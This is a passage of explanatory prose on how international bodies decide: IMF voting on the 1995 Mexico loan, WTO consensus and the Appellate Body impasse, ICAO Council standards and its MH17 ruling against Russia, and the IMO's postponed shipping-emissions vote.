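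The Board met again on 1 February and approved the $17.8 billion. Portugal recalls that the abstentions were large, as they were on a loan to Argentina in 2002. He does not say who abstained on Mexico, though the European directors had been the main critics.

The Board approved the loan 26 days after Mexico requested it. Agreeing the terms took the first 20 days, and preparing for the Board meeting took the last six. A formal vote on 12 January could not have released any money, because Mexico and the staff had not yet agreed the terms. It might have settled how much the Fund was willing to lend, and according to the official history, doubts about that were one of two reasons the talks took so long. Once Camdessus asked for the larger sum, the Board approved it within a day.

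The majority power probably saved time on that last day. Under unanimity, Germany or Britain could have held up the loan until its objections were met. Under the Fund's rules, their directors could delay it only by finding enough votes to defeat it, and abstaining would not help. Camdessus had also left them little time to find allies, and rejecting the loan could have brought on the default they were meeting to prevent. His control of the timing and the threat to resign may have mattered as much as the voting rule.

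### Protection for small members or cover for large ones

Murilo Portugal thinks consensus protects countries with few votes. Developing countries are in the minority on the Board, and in a formal vote the majority could ignore them. When the chair seeks broad agreement, directors with a good argument can win changes that their votes alone would not secure. Industrial countries benefit too, because borrowers are more willing to accept weighted voting if the majority does not always use it against them. The Fund also relies on its members to carry out most of its policies, so it helps if members have had a say in those policies.

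He applies this argument mainly to general policy. Consensus-building plays little part in decisions on loans. He says these decisions matter most to the industrial countries as creditors, so they lose little by accepting consensus-building elsewhere. He also thought consensus-building was weakening, partly because the G-7 often arrived with a position it had already announced and would not change.

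Crisis lending is much less equal, according to Stone's *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, which covers six crises from Mexico in 1995 to Argentina in 2001. Stone finds that in an emergency the G-7 governments make the real decisions in informal talks outside the Board, usually including a conference call between their deputy finance ministers. The United States played a central role in all six cases. These talks are quick and flexible, but they leave little record of who decided what. The Board then approves the result, which gives it legal authority.

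Mexico fits only part of this description. The United States was central, but its G-7 partners had little say in the final package. Lawrence Summers, a senior US Treasury official, met their deputies in Paris on 29 January, and they thought he had promised to consult them before choosing an alternative to the guarantees. Two days later the Americans announced one without consulting them. The case is especially useful because the Europeans and Americans disagreed. Stone finds that in most of the six crises, American preferences did not differ much from those of the other G-7 countries or of the Fund itself, which makes it hard to tell whose influence produced the result.

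In an earlier study of 26 post-communist countries, Stone found that those receiving substantial American aid faced much shorter suspensions when they missed the conditions of their IMF loans. Aid from other rich countries had no such effect. Countries that receive American aid may differ in ways that also affect how the Fund treats them, but the pattern is what one would expect if the United States intervened on behalf of its friends. According to Stone, major shareholders usually press management directly to propose a waiver, so any such intervention would be hard to trace in the Board's records.

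Formal votes would have made each director's position clearer, though they would not have changed the American share. The minutes already record individual views, but the public has to wait to read them. The U.S. Treasury has published a list of American votes on country programmes. Stone wants the Fund to release its internal papers once they are no longer in use. Portugal was willing to have the Fund publish directors' positions soon after a policy vote, but not after a loan decision, because news of a divided Board could unsettle the markets the loan was meant to calm.

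## The WTO: a voting rule set aside

Votes in the IMF roughly follow economic size, so a majority there usually includes the countries whose money funds its loans. The WTO, which makes trade rules for its 166 members and settles disputes over those rules, gives its members equal votes, so a majority could consist of countries that together do little of the world's trade. Members have set their majority power aside since the end of 1995.

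### What Articles IX and X allow

Under Article IX of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, "the matter at issue shall be decided by voting". The European Union has as many votes as it has member states, so it has 27 and the United States has one. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast. Other decisions need the support of a fraction of the entire membership, so absences and abstentions count against them, as they do under the IMF's special majorities.

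| Decision | Majority needed if consensus fails | Approximate number of the 166 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes cast | 84 if all vote |
| Admitting a new member | Two-thirds of all members | 111 |
| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | Two-thirds of all members | 111 |
| Interpreting the agreements | Three-quarters of all members | 125 |
| Waiving a member's obligation | Three-quarters of all members | 125 |
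| Adding an agreement among only some members | No vote allowed | None |

Article X also protects a member that loses a vote on an amendment. Two-thirds of the members can submit the amendment to governments for acceptance, but if it changes rights or obligations, it binds only those that accept it. However, three-quarters of the members can set a deadline after which a government that still refuses must either leave or get the others' consent to stay. A few provisions can change only if every member accepts. They include Articles IX and X and the most-favoured-nation rule for goods, which requires a member to offer every other member its best tariff.

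Of the decisions that WTO members can take by vote, an interpretation of the agreements is most like the Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments. In *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, a legal assessment of the consensus practice, Ehlermann and Ehring (2005) conclude that an interpretation would bind all members, including those that voted against it. But members may not use one to bypass the amendment rules, and by 2005 they had never adopted one.

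Even under the written rules, these procedures are slow. Members can spend 90 days looking for consensus on a waiver before they vote, and a postal ballot can take another 30.

### From votes to consensus

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that governed world trade before the WTO, did not mention consensus. Each party had one vote and a majority decided. In the early years the chair often ruled on what a provision meant, and the parties either accepted the ruling or held a roll-call vote. In May 1959 they adopted a recommendation on transport insurance by 22 votes to 7, with 4 abstentions. GATT's legal guide, published in 1995, listed this as the most recent recorded vote on anything except granting waivers and admitting new members.

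The guide omits at least one vote. In 1985 the United States called for and got a vote on whether to hold a special session to launch a new round of trade talks. But the parties settled the terms of those talks, which became the Uruguay Round, through a package deal.

Voting on waivers and new members remained routine, though the parties had often reached consensus beforehand. In 1990 the European Economic Community surprised delegates at the annual session by asking for a roll call on a waiver for East Germany's trade preferences with former Soviet bloc countries. Many had no time to get instructions, but the chairman went straight to the vote.

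Decolonisation is the usual explanation for the shift towards consensus, since it gave developing countries a large majority. Ehlermann and Ehring accept this only in part, because consensus was already common before most of those countries joined.

Fear of that majority did shape the WTO's charter. The European Community and Canada began work on a new trade organisation during the Uruguay Round, and the United States joined the drafting late. It disliked the draft's voting rules, which it considered stronger than GATT's and a threat to its sovereignty. According to Ehlermann and Ehring, it set out to make decisions as difficult as possible. It obtained the three-quarters requirement for interpretations and the limits on binding a member through an amendment. It also worried that developing countries would vote themselves out of their new obligations, and the final text requires consensus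 to give a member extra time to phase in a commitment. The negotiators still kept voting for most other decisions, which suggests that they expected to use it.

In July 1995 the General Council, in which all members sit, held a postal ballot on Ecuador's membership and several waivers, although members had already reached consensus on the contents of these decisions. Few ballots came back, and they came late, which was a problem because such decisions need two-thirds or three-quarters of the entire membership. On 15 November 1995 the Council agreed to decide on waivers and new members by consensus from then on. Under the agreed statement, members will vote if consensus fails, and any member may ask for a vote. Richard Steinberg's remark that there has been no voting at the WTO is therefore not quite true of its first year.

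### Why large markets accept an equal vote

Formally, the United States has the same power to block a WTO decision as Honduras. Steinberg argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that countries with large markets can accept this because their real influence lies outside the rules. Suppose a country sells a third of its exports to the United States but buys only one per cent of American exports. If the talks collapse and the United States makes separate deals with other countries, the smaller country loses far more. Its government may therefore drop an objection that it has the right to maintain. Steinberg described this as invisible weighting, because market size affects how freely members can use their equal vetoes.

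He also explained why countries with large markets would want to keep the rule that gives every member an equal say. Consensus stops a majority from outvoting them, and agreements reached under it look more legitimate than those reached by openly unequal votes. Through the bargaining, they also learn what weaker countries want and will tolerate, which helps them draft a package that nobody will block.

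His main example is the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994. Many developing countries disliked the new rules on patents and services, and would have preferred to reject them and keep the benefits of the old GATT. The United States and the European Community prevented this by joining the WTO, whose members had to accept nearly all the agreements together, and then withdrawing from the old GATT. Their withdrawal ended their obligation to give GATT tariff treatment to countries that did not join the WTO. The WTO charter made this possible by declaring the new version of GATT "legally distinct" from the 1947 one. A government could refuse to join, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

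The example shows that powerful states can use exit to get what they want, and that it is not only a response to being outvoted. It is less clear how much the threat contributed to the result. Developing countries also gained from the package, which included a promise to phase out quotas on their textile exports, so some might have signed anyway.

Ehlermann and Ehring agree with much of the argument. They call consensus a partial substitute for weighted voting, because a government that is alone in blocking consensus comes under pressure that only large members can withstand for long. Negotiators therefore give more weight in their drafts to members that are unlikely to back down.

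Later events fit Steinberg's account less well. The ministerial conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed, although the United States and the European Union wanted agreements from both. In 2026 Brazil blocked a decision that the United States badly wanted, and India is still holding up an investment agreement that most members support. Neither is a small economy, so a member's power to veto may still depend on the size of its economy. But these cases show that American and European market power no longer guarantees agreement, if it ever did. A threat to leave may also work better at the end of a long negotiation, when everyone has something to lose, than when members with large markets are asking for something new.

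Payton's rival explanation is that states in the voting minority want consensus whether or not they are powerful. This fits the United States in 1993, which was both powerful and likely to lose votes. It fits the present debate less well, because the African Group, the least developed countries and India are among the firmest defenders of consensus, even though developing countries together have enough votes to win. But winning a vote would gain them little if the rich members could refuse the resulting obligations, while a veto lets them stop rules they dislike. The *Financial Express*, in *Geneva talks hold out promise*, also attributes the insistence on consensus to a fear of new obligations.

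### What the consensus practice costs

Ehlermann and Ehring think consensus works well in most cases because it gives decisions broad support and avoids alienating countries whose cooperation the decisions depend on. It can even be easier than voting, because a vote requires more than half of the members to be present, and the WTO does not apply that requirement to consensus decisions.

Their main criticism is that negotiators no longer bargain under the threat of a vote. Because everyone knows that no vote will follow, a government that objects risks isolation but not defeat. An objection also leads only to more consultations, whereas losing a formal vote would kill a proposal. As membership grows, so does the chance that at least one government will object to any given proposal.

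The dispute over medicines for poor countries shows how one member can delay a decision when the WTO acts by consensus. In 2001 ministers promised to find a way for countries without their own drug industry to use the WTO's rules on producing patented medicines without the patent holder's consent. They set a deadline of December 2002. One member rejected the draft waiver, and the others did not get its agreement until 30 August 2003. No government asked for a vote, although some campaigners described the issue as a matter of life or death for thousands of people in Africa.

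A vote could have saved much of those eight months if three-quarters of the members had been willing to outvote the objector. Fear of defection does not easily explain why they didn't vote, because a waiver would have released other countries from an obligation without requiring the objector to do anything. Governments may still have feared retaliation elsewhere, or a precedent that others could later use against them.

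Ehlermann and Ehring wanted members to keep voting available as a visible last resort, starting with procedural questions. They also wanted committees to follow an existing but often ignored rule that requires them to send deadlocked matters to the General Council, where blocking is more conspicuous. They did not want routine votes or narrow majorities. With one vote per member, a bare majority could represent very little trade, and the United States would find such results hard to accept because it has one vote while the European Union has many.

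### The Appellate Body: could members have voted?

In a WTO dispute, a panel rules first and the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body. Under the old GATT, the loser could block a ruling by refusing to join the consensus to adopt it. The WTO reversed this rule, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

In 2005 Ehlermann and Ehring cited the choice of Appellate Body judges as a difficult matter that consensus had handled well. The United States later began blocking new appointments, alleging that the Body had overstepped its mandate. According to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. On 25 September 2026 the United States for the 100th time blocked members from starting the selection process (McLoone, *US Blocks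 WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no one to hear the case. The WTO's legal director counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). This has in effect restored the veto that losing governments had under GATT. Many have chosen not to use it. Members had brought 55 new disputes by October 2026.

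The legal case for a vote depends on which body holds it. The Dispute Settlement Body, which is the General Council meeting in another capacity, appoints the judges. Under a footnote to Article IX, that body may decide only as the dispute rules provide. Those rules require consensus for appointments, so a vote there would almost certainly be unlawful.

Supporters of a vote would therefore have to take the decision elsewhere. Article IV gives the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, authority over "all matters under any of the Multilateral Trade Agreements", which include the dispute rules. The General Council exercises this authority between conferences, and the footnote restricts the Council only when it meets as the Dispute Settlement Body. On this reading, the Council could meet in its ordinary capacity and, if it failed to reach consensus, fill the seats by a majority of the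 votes cast.

But Article IV also says that the Conference must follow the decision-making requirements of the agreement concerned. If the dispute rules require consensus for appointments, that requirement may still apply when the members meet as the Conference. Three-quarters of the members could adopt an interpretation that it does not. The United States would have a strong argument that this amounts to amending the dispute rules, which also takes consensus.

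In an earlier dispute over cotton subsidies, Brazil asked for the appointment of a facilitator to gather information, and the United States objected. The WTO Secretariat insisted on consensus, and members never appointed a facilitator. Ehlermann and Ehring thought members could vote, because the appointment came under the subsidies agreement and not the dispute rules. The argument for a vote on Appellate Body judges is weaker, since the dispute rules govern their appointment.

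This legal doubt is probably one reason members did not try to appoint judges by vote. Suppose they had, and the new judges had upheld a small exporting country's complaint against American tariffs. The United States could have called the appointments invalid and kept the tariffs. The exporting country could have raised its own tariffs on American goods in response, but that might have hurt its consumers more than the United States. Governments that supported the appointments also had reason to worry that voting would spread to other decisions, because each expects to be in the minority on some issue.

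The habit of not voting may have contributed to the crisis. In November 2000 an overwhelming majority of members attacked the Appellate Body for saying it could accept unsolicited briefs from outsiders. They could have corrected it by adopting an interpretation with a three-quarters vote, but never tried. Ehlermann and Ehring warned that judges whom nobody could correct would lose legitimacy, and the United States later made a similar complaint. But it is far from certain that three-quarters of the members would have supported the other US objections.

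In 2020 some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, instead set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. The arrangement covers only members that join, so they did not need American consent, but it also does not help a member that wins a case against the United States. In the autumn of 2026 the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was still urging Indonesia to join.

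### Yaoundé and the proposals to change consensus

The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 ended without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Its most visible failure concerned members' promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films, which they had renewed regularly since 1998. The United States wanted to make the promise permanent. Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026) reported that India would accept two more years.

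The last obstacle was Brazil, whose opening position was also two years. Diplomats drafted a compromise that would extend the promise for four years, plus a fifth to wind it down, and Brazil countered with four years and a review halfway through. Neither version won consensus. Japan Today's *WTO suffers fresh blow after trade reform push hits wall in Cameroon* quotes an American official accusing Brazil of opposing a "near-consensus document" and a Brazilian diplomat saying "the U.S. wanted the sky". The promise lapsed at the end of the month.

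Article IX appears to allow a majority to renew such a promise, though an outvoted government could argue that a ban on its customs duties is a new obligation that requires an amendment. A vote might not have given the United States what it wanted either. Many developing countries opposed a long extension because they expected to lose tax revenue, so a short extension probably had the best chance of winning a majority.

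The deadlock over investment has a different cause. The WTO announced that an agreement to make investment in developing countries easier had 129 co-sponsors at Yaoundé, more than three-quarters of the membership. But Article X allows members to add an agreement of this kind to WTO law "exclusively by consensus", so India can block it however many members support it. India also argues that investment is not a trade matter. Supporters of a separate agreement on digital trade asked the General Council to add it in February and December 2025 and failed both times. At Yaoundé, 66 members decided to go ahead with it among themselves.

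In December 2025 the diplomat leading the reform talks had reported that no member questioned decision-making by consensus, according to the WTO. Several governments nevertheless want to make blocking harder. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, sorts their proposals by what each would require in law:

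- Australia argues that Article IX already allows a vote when consensus fails, so members need only change their practice. It also suggests a lower standard of consensus for procedural matters, which only sustained opposition from an important group could block.
- The European Union wants governments to account for their objections. Switzerland suggests an understanding that members will not block a decision that leaves their interests unaffected and requires nothing of them.
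- Argentina would let agreements among some members enter WTO law once enough countries had joined. An objector would have to show in writing that a vital national interest was at stake.
- The United States would run such agreements outside the WTO for a fixed period before asking to bring them in.

Naidu points out that every member must accept any amendment to the consensus rule or to the rule on adding agreements. The governments most attached to their veto would therefore have to agree to give it up. Argentina's proposal and the second stage of the American one both face this obstacle.

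Australia's argument about voting does not require changing the text. African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reply that three-quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule. The practice was less constant than they claim, since GATT parties voted on waivers and new members for decades, and the 1995 statement expressly kept voting available for both. Their argument is stronger for other decisions, because votes on those were already rare before the WTO existed. Even if Australia is right about the law, some government would have to be the first to ask for a vote, and a majority would have to support it.

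The United States has proposed that members declare, by a three-quarters vote, that each government may judge for itself when national security justifies breaking trade rules. A panel could then only note a government's claim, not review it. The declaration would use the members' power to interpret the agreements, a power the United States worked to restrict in 1993.

The General Council met on 5 and 6 October 2026 but agreed nothing on reform or digital duties, according to McLoone (2026) in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Later that month, members discussing decision-making turned to papers from China, India and Britain on flexibility for members with different capacities and on agreements among smaller groups (WTO, 2026). Members are aiming for some result at their next ministerial conference, in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggests that their more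 realistic aim is to keep the discussion going until the politics change.

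## ICAO: aviation standards adopted by a two-thirds Council

WTO members no longer use their power to vote. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets technical rules for international flights, still votes on at least some changes to those rules, although its members seem to settle most disagreements beforehand. Its Council also votes on disputes between governments. In May 2025 it found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia is challenging that decision in court.

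### From a Council vote to a binding standard

ICAO's founding treaty is the Chicago Convention of December 1944. ICAO publishes the official text as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). The convention's annexes contain the technical standards, on subjects from pilot licences to aircraft noise. ICAO has 193 member states, but an elected Council, which had 36 members until late 2026, adopts the annexes.

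Under Article 90, the Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its members to adopt or amend an annex, which meant 24 of the 36. Thirteen members could therefore block a proposal, even by abstaining or staying away. After adopting a text, the Council sends it to every member state. The text becomes effective three months later, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all member states (97 governments) registers disapproval. Shipping rules also rely on this kind of tacit acceptance.

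Twenty-four governments, about an eighth of the membership, could therefore change the rules for everyone. A government outside the Council has no vote on adoption and can stop an amendment only by persuading 96 others to object within a few months. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, every party can vote on an adjustment.

On 19 and 20 November 2026, the member states chose Indonesia, Oman, Turkey and Ethiopia to fill four additional Council seats, according to *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet RT. With 40 members, an amendment needs 27 votes, so 14 members can block it.

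### How the Council adopts amendments

In early 2017 the Council adopted five changes to the annexes at one session. The *Report on ICAO Council 210th session*, from Poland's civil aviation authority (ULC), gives the votes on two of them.

| Subject | Recorded vote | Proposed date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot licences | 35 to 0 | 9 November 2017 |
| Tracking of airliners | 36 to 0 | 8 November 2018 |
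| Aircraft noise | No count given | 1 January 2018 |
| Engine emissions | No count given | 1 January 2018, except for a new particle standard |
| Carbon dioxide from aeroplanes | No count given | 1 January 2018, with other dates for some aeroplanes |

Nobody abstained in either recorded vote, and the only missing vote was an absent representative's. Members may also have voted on the three environmental changes, since ULC says only that the Council adopted them. One session is too little evidence to say how often an amendment divides the Council, but in these two cases, unlike in the practice at the WTO and under the Montreal Protocol, members held a formal vote even though they all agreed.

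The Council decides much of its other business without a vote count. At the same 2017 session, the President proposed changes to a policy on dealings with outside organisations. The Council treated the proposal as agreed once a majority of representatives had supported it, which resembles the IMF's "sense of the meeting" more than consensus. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2024), which covers a meeting that March, shows members agreeing to or approving many items with no vote count. Because the incumbent was the only candidate for Secretary General, members also waived the secret ballot and reappointed him by acclamation.

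The Council's procedure for minor appointments is much like the IMF's lapse-of-time procedure. On 5 January 2024 the President emailed members about a Chinese nominee to a technical body. Nobody had commented by 11 January, and the appointment took effect the next day.

Contested elections do go to a vote. In late 2025 the Council chose its President by secret ballot, and a candidate needed 19 votes to win, according to ICAO. Member states also elect the Council by secret ballot. Russia lost its bid for a seat in 2022 with 80 votes, six short of the minimum, according to FlightGlobal.

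Governments have several chances to object to amendments before the Council meets. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, prepares most of the proposals, and ICAO circulates drafts to governments by letter. The European Union settles its position in advance. Before the Council's March 2020 session, the European Commission proposed supporting all the listed amendments, which covered eleven annexes, and commenting only on details, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. The EU governments then decided that those with seats on the Council would express the common position "acting jointly", according to EU Monitor (2020). By the time the Council votes, a proposal that faced serious opposition has probably changed or failed to reach the agenda.

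### The right to file a difference

A government that loses the vote on a standard can still avoid following it. Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. It must notify ICAO of the difference, but it does not need the Council's permission or have to prove that compliance is impossible.

When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to notify the Council, which must then tell all the other states. An amendment normally takes at least three months to become effective, so a government can give notice before the new standard applies to anyone.

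This right to opt out makes losing a vote matter much less than it would under the Montreal Protocol, which has no opt-out from adjustments. A government that opposes a new rule on pilot training can notify ICAO and keep its old rule, so it has less reason to fight the amendment in the Council, and the majority has less reason to weaken the text to win its support. The unanimous votes of 2017 fit this explanation, but governments may simply have had little to disagree about, because airlines from every country benefit from common rules.

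A country that files a difference may lawfully keep a lower standard for its aircraft, but they may then be able to fly only at home. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft can fly to another country only with that country's permission. A difference is therefore more useful to a country with a large domestic market than to one whose airlines depend on foreign airports.

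This flexibility reduces uniformity, which is the main reason for having international standards. An airline that flies to forty countries has to know where each of them departs from the annexes, and a pilot may find that a familiar procedure works differently at the next airport. The system also depends on governments reporting their differences honestly, because other countries cannot prepare for differences they don't know about.

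Sometimes the Council instead changes a standard to fit what states already do. The old standard on pilot licences did not allow for states that automatically accepted one another's licences under a formal agreement and common regulations. A 2017 amendment made this practice compliant, and nobody voted against it. The EU has also committed itself to following new standards. In June 2020 it decided that it would notify compliance with an amendment to the annex on aviation communications after the amendment was adopted, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)218* (2020) sets out.

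### How long a new standard takes

After adoption, an amendment becomes part of its annex on the effective date, and states are expected to start following it on the applicability date. All five changes of early 2017 were due to become effective that July, a few months after the Council adopted them. The change on pilot licences was due to apply four months after its effective date, and the change on tracking airliners sixteen months after.

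ICAO had taken up the tracking of airliners after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. The 2017 amendment added to existing provisions and was intended to make them easier to put into practice. It became applicable more than four and a half years after the disappearance. The longest wait after adoption was the sixteen months between the effective date and the applicability date. Outvoting members could not have shortened that wait, because every Council member supported the amendment.

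In an emergency the Council could set an earlier applicability date. It has less control over the effective date, because Article 90 allows it to extend the three-month period but not to shorten it. Governments that want to act sooner can change their own regulations.

States can also release themselves from the rules. Article 89 leaves states affected by a war, whether fighting or neutral, free to act as they see fit, and gives the same freedom to any state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. A new standard might therefore not bind some of the governments most involved in a crisis.

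ICAO has also tried sharing information, which does not require a new standard, through an online repository where governments could post warnings about flying over or near conflict zones. New postings fell sharply after July 2016, and few people were using the site by January 2017. States and airlines had meanwhile developed their own systems. The members could have voted to keep the repository open, but that would not have produced any warnings. In early 2017 the Council replaced it with links that states could choose to provide to their governments' websites.

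### Disputes between governments

Under Article 84, the Council also decides disputes between states about what the Convention means or how it applies, if negotiations fail and either state asks it to. A Council member that is a party to the dispute may not vote. The decision needs a majority of the Council rather than two-thirds. The losing state cannot avoid the decision by filing a difference, but it can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, or to an arbitration tribunal.

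Even so, the Council has seldom used this power. *The legal concerns of the settlement disputes by the council*, a law journal article, counts only ten cases in 80 years and attributes the low number to the Council's increasingly diplomatic role. Members have often preferred to let the parties keep negotiating. Brazil brought a case against the United States in 2016. The two were still negotiating during the pandemic, when the Council welcomed their progress, according to ICAO's *Settlement of differences*. Until the MH17 case, the Council had never ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states.

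### The decision on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile hit Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands asked the Council to find that Russia had violated Article 3 bis, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The Council took a year to decide, by a vote, to hear the case (Reuters, *U.N. aviation council votes to hear MH17 case against Russia*, 2023). Russia stopped taking part in June 2024. Its foreign ministry said it did not recognise the Council's authority over the case or any resulting decision, according to RUAviation. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were well founded in fact and in law. ICAO (2025) called this the first such ruling in its history.

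Malaysia's news agency reported that the Council voted behind closed doors and did not disclose the full results (Bernama, 2025). The Dutch government reported "a large majority" (Government.nl, *ICAO Council*, 2025), and the UK Government reported "a clear majority" in its *MH17* statement. Both governments welcomed the outcome, so their descriptions are not neutral, but at least 19 members must have voted in favour. The secrecy allowed members to find against Russia without making their votes public.

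Compromise was much harder here than on a technical standard such as a noise limit, where experts can adjust the figure or the date until nearly everyone accepts it. Whether Russia had violated the Convention was a yes-or-no question, and Russia had left the proceedings a year before the vote. Australia and the Netherlands wanted a formal finding, which the Council could make without Russia's cooperation.

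They also wanted Russia to negotiate reparations, which does depend on Russia. They had asked the Council to order the talks and supervise them, so that Russia would negotiate in good faith and to a timetable. The Council issued its final decision on 30 June 2025. *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complaining that the Council had demanded such talks.

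Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Its main argument, as summarised by the American Society of International Law, is that under Article 89 the Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. As a fallback, Russia disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia. Zakharova has also complained more generally that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. That is true in every Article 84 case, so any state that loses one can say it lost a political vote.

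Iran also appealed to the court in April 2025, after the Council rejected its objections to hearing a case about Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which Iran's military shot down in January 2020. The Council had not yet ruled on the merits when Iran appealed, according to the application published by the ICJ (2025).

Russia filed its written arguments on 29 June 2026. That September, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine restated the Council's finding in Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). They noted that the European Court of Human Rights had also found Russia responsible in 2025. In November, Zakharova said that the appeal had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was "frozen", according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

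She appears to be right about the freeze, because Article 86 suspends most Council decisions, including this one, until the court has ruled on the appeal. Under the Convention, a state in default loses its vote in the Assembly and the Council, but Russia has had no Council vote since its defeat in the 2022 election. Australia and the Netherlands won the vote, but more than four years after bringing the case they still cannot enforce the decision against Russia.

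## The International Maritime Organization: the emissions vote of 2025 and its aftermath

At ICAO, governments that wanted a ruling against Russia could get one without Russia's help. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can also decide by majority, but it relies on governments to apply its rules to the ships on their registers. In April 2025 its members approved draft rules that would put the first global price on greenhouse gas emissions. They met in October to adopt the rules but voted to postpone the decision for a year. In December 2026 they postponed it again, this time without a vote.

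### How a MARPOL amendment passes

The rules would amend MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. IMO's 176 member states negotiate such changes in its Marine Environment Protection Committee, which first approves a draft and then adopts it at a later meeting. Article 16 of MARPOL, which acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) gives in full as part of South African law, sets out the usual steps for changing the technical annexes:

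1. The Secretary-General sends the proposal to governments at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties to MARPOL that are present and voting must support it. For an optional annex, only the states bound by that annex count as parties.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of the size of ships.
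4. If too few object, the amendment enters into force six months later.

The third step is tacit acceptance, which IMO introduced because the older method had failed. Under earlier conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments amended the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, and none of the amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The committee can still choose the older method when it adopts a change to an annex, which would give opponents a much better chance of stopping the change.

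Opponents who lose the vote on adoption will find it hard to collect enough objections afterwards. Suppose an annex has 105 parties, 90 of them vote, and an amendment passes by 60 votes to 30. Blocking it then takes 35 objections, so the 30 opponents have to win over five more governments. They may find it easier to block the amendment by tonnage, because shipowners register much of the world's fleet in a few countries, including Liberia and Panama. A small group of governments could therefore stop an amendment that every other party supports.

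A single government can also opt out by declaring, before the amendment enters into force, that it does not accept it. The other governments must then treat it as a non-party for that amendment only. A government can also declare that the amendment will not bind it until it gives express approval. In this respect MARPOL is closer to ICAO's system of differences than to the Montreal Protocol.

### The Net-Zero Framework

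The draft rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage. These ships produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Shipping accounts for nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

The framework's fuel standard would require each ship to reduce its emissions per unit of energy used, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as from burning it. The standard has two targets, one stricter than the other, and both tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on whether it had met the less strict one. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks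 yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains this design and notes that small island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. They therefore saw the framework as a compromise even before the argument over adopting it began.

Cleaner fuels cost more than conventional fuel oil. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) gives average prices in Singapore for October 2026. Conventional fuel oil cost $22.78 per gigajoule of energy, a biofuel blend $27, liquefied natural gas $28.48 and sustainable methanol $48.47. Switching a ship entirely from fuel oil to sustainable methanol would more than double its fuel bill. Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 per cent of the fuel ships burn, but the IMO's minimum target for 2030 is 5 per cent.

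### October 2025: a vote to postpone

The committee met in a special session in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing adoption for a year, and governments agreed, according to the Associated Press report *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (ABC News, 2026). The *MEPC 84 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, Liberia's ship registry, records that the governments decided by roll-call vote. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) calls the result "razor-thin".

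In a roll call, each government votes by name, so countries that feared American sanctions could not support the framework discreetly. ICAO's Council members, by contrast, could find against Russia without making their votes public. Postponement may also have appealed to governments that did not want to oppose a climate measure or be punished for supporting it.

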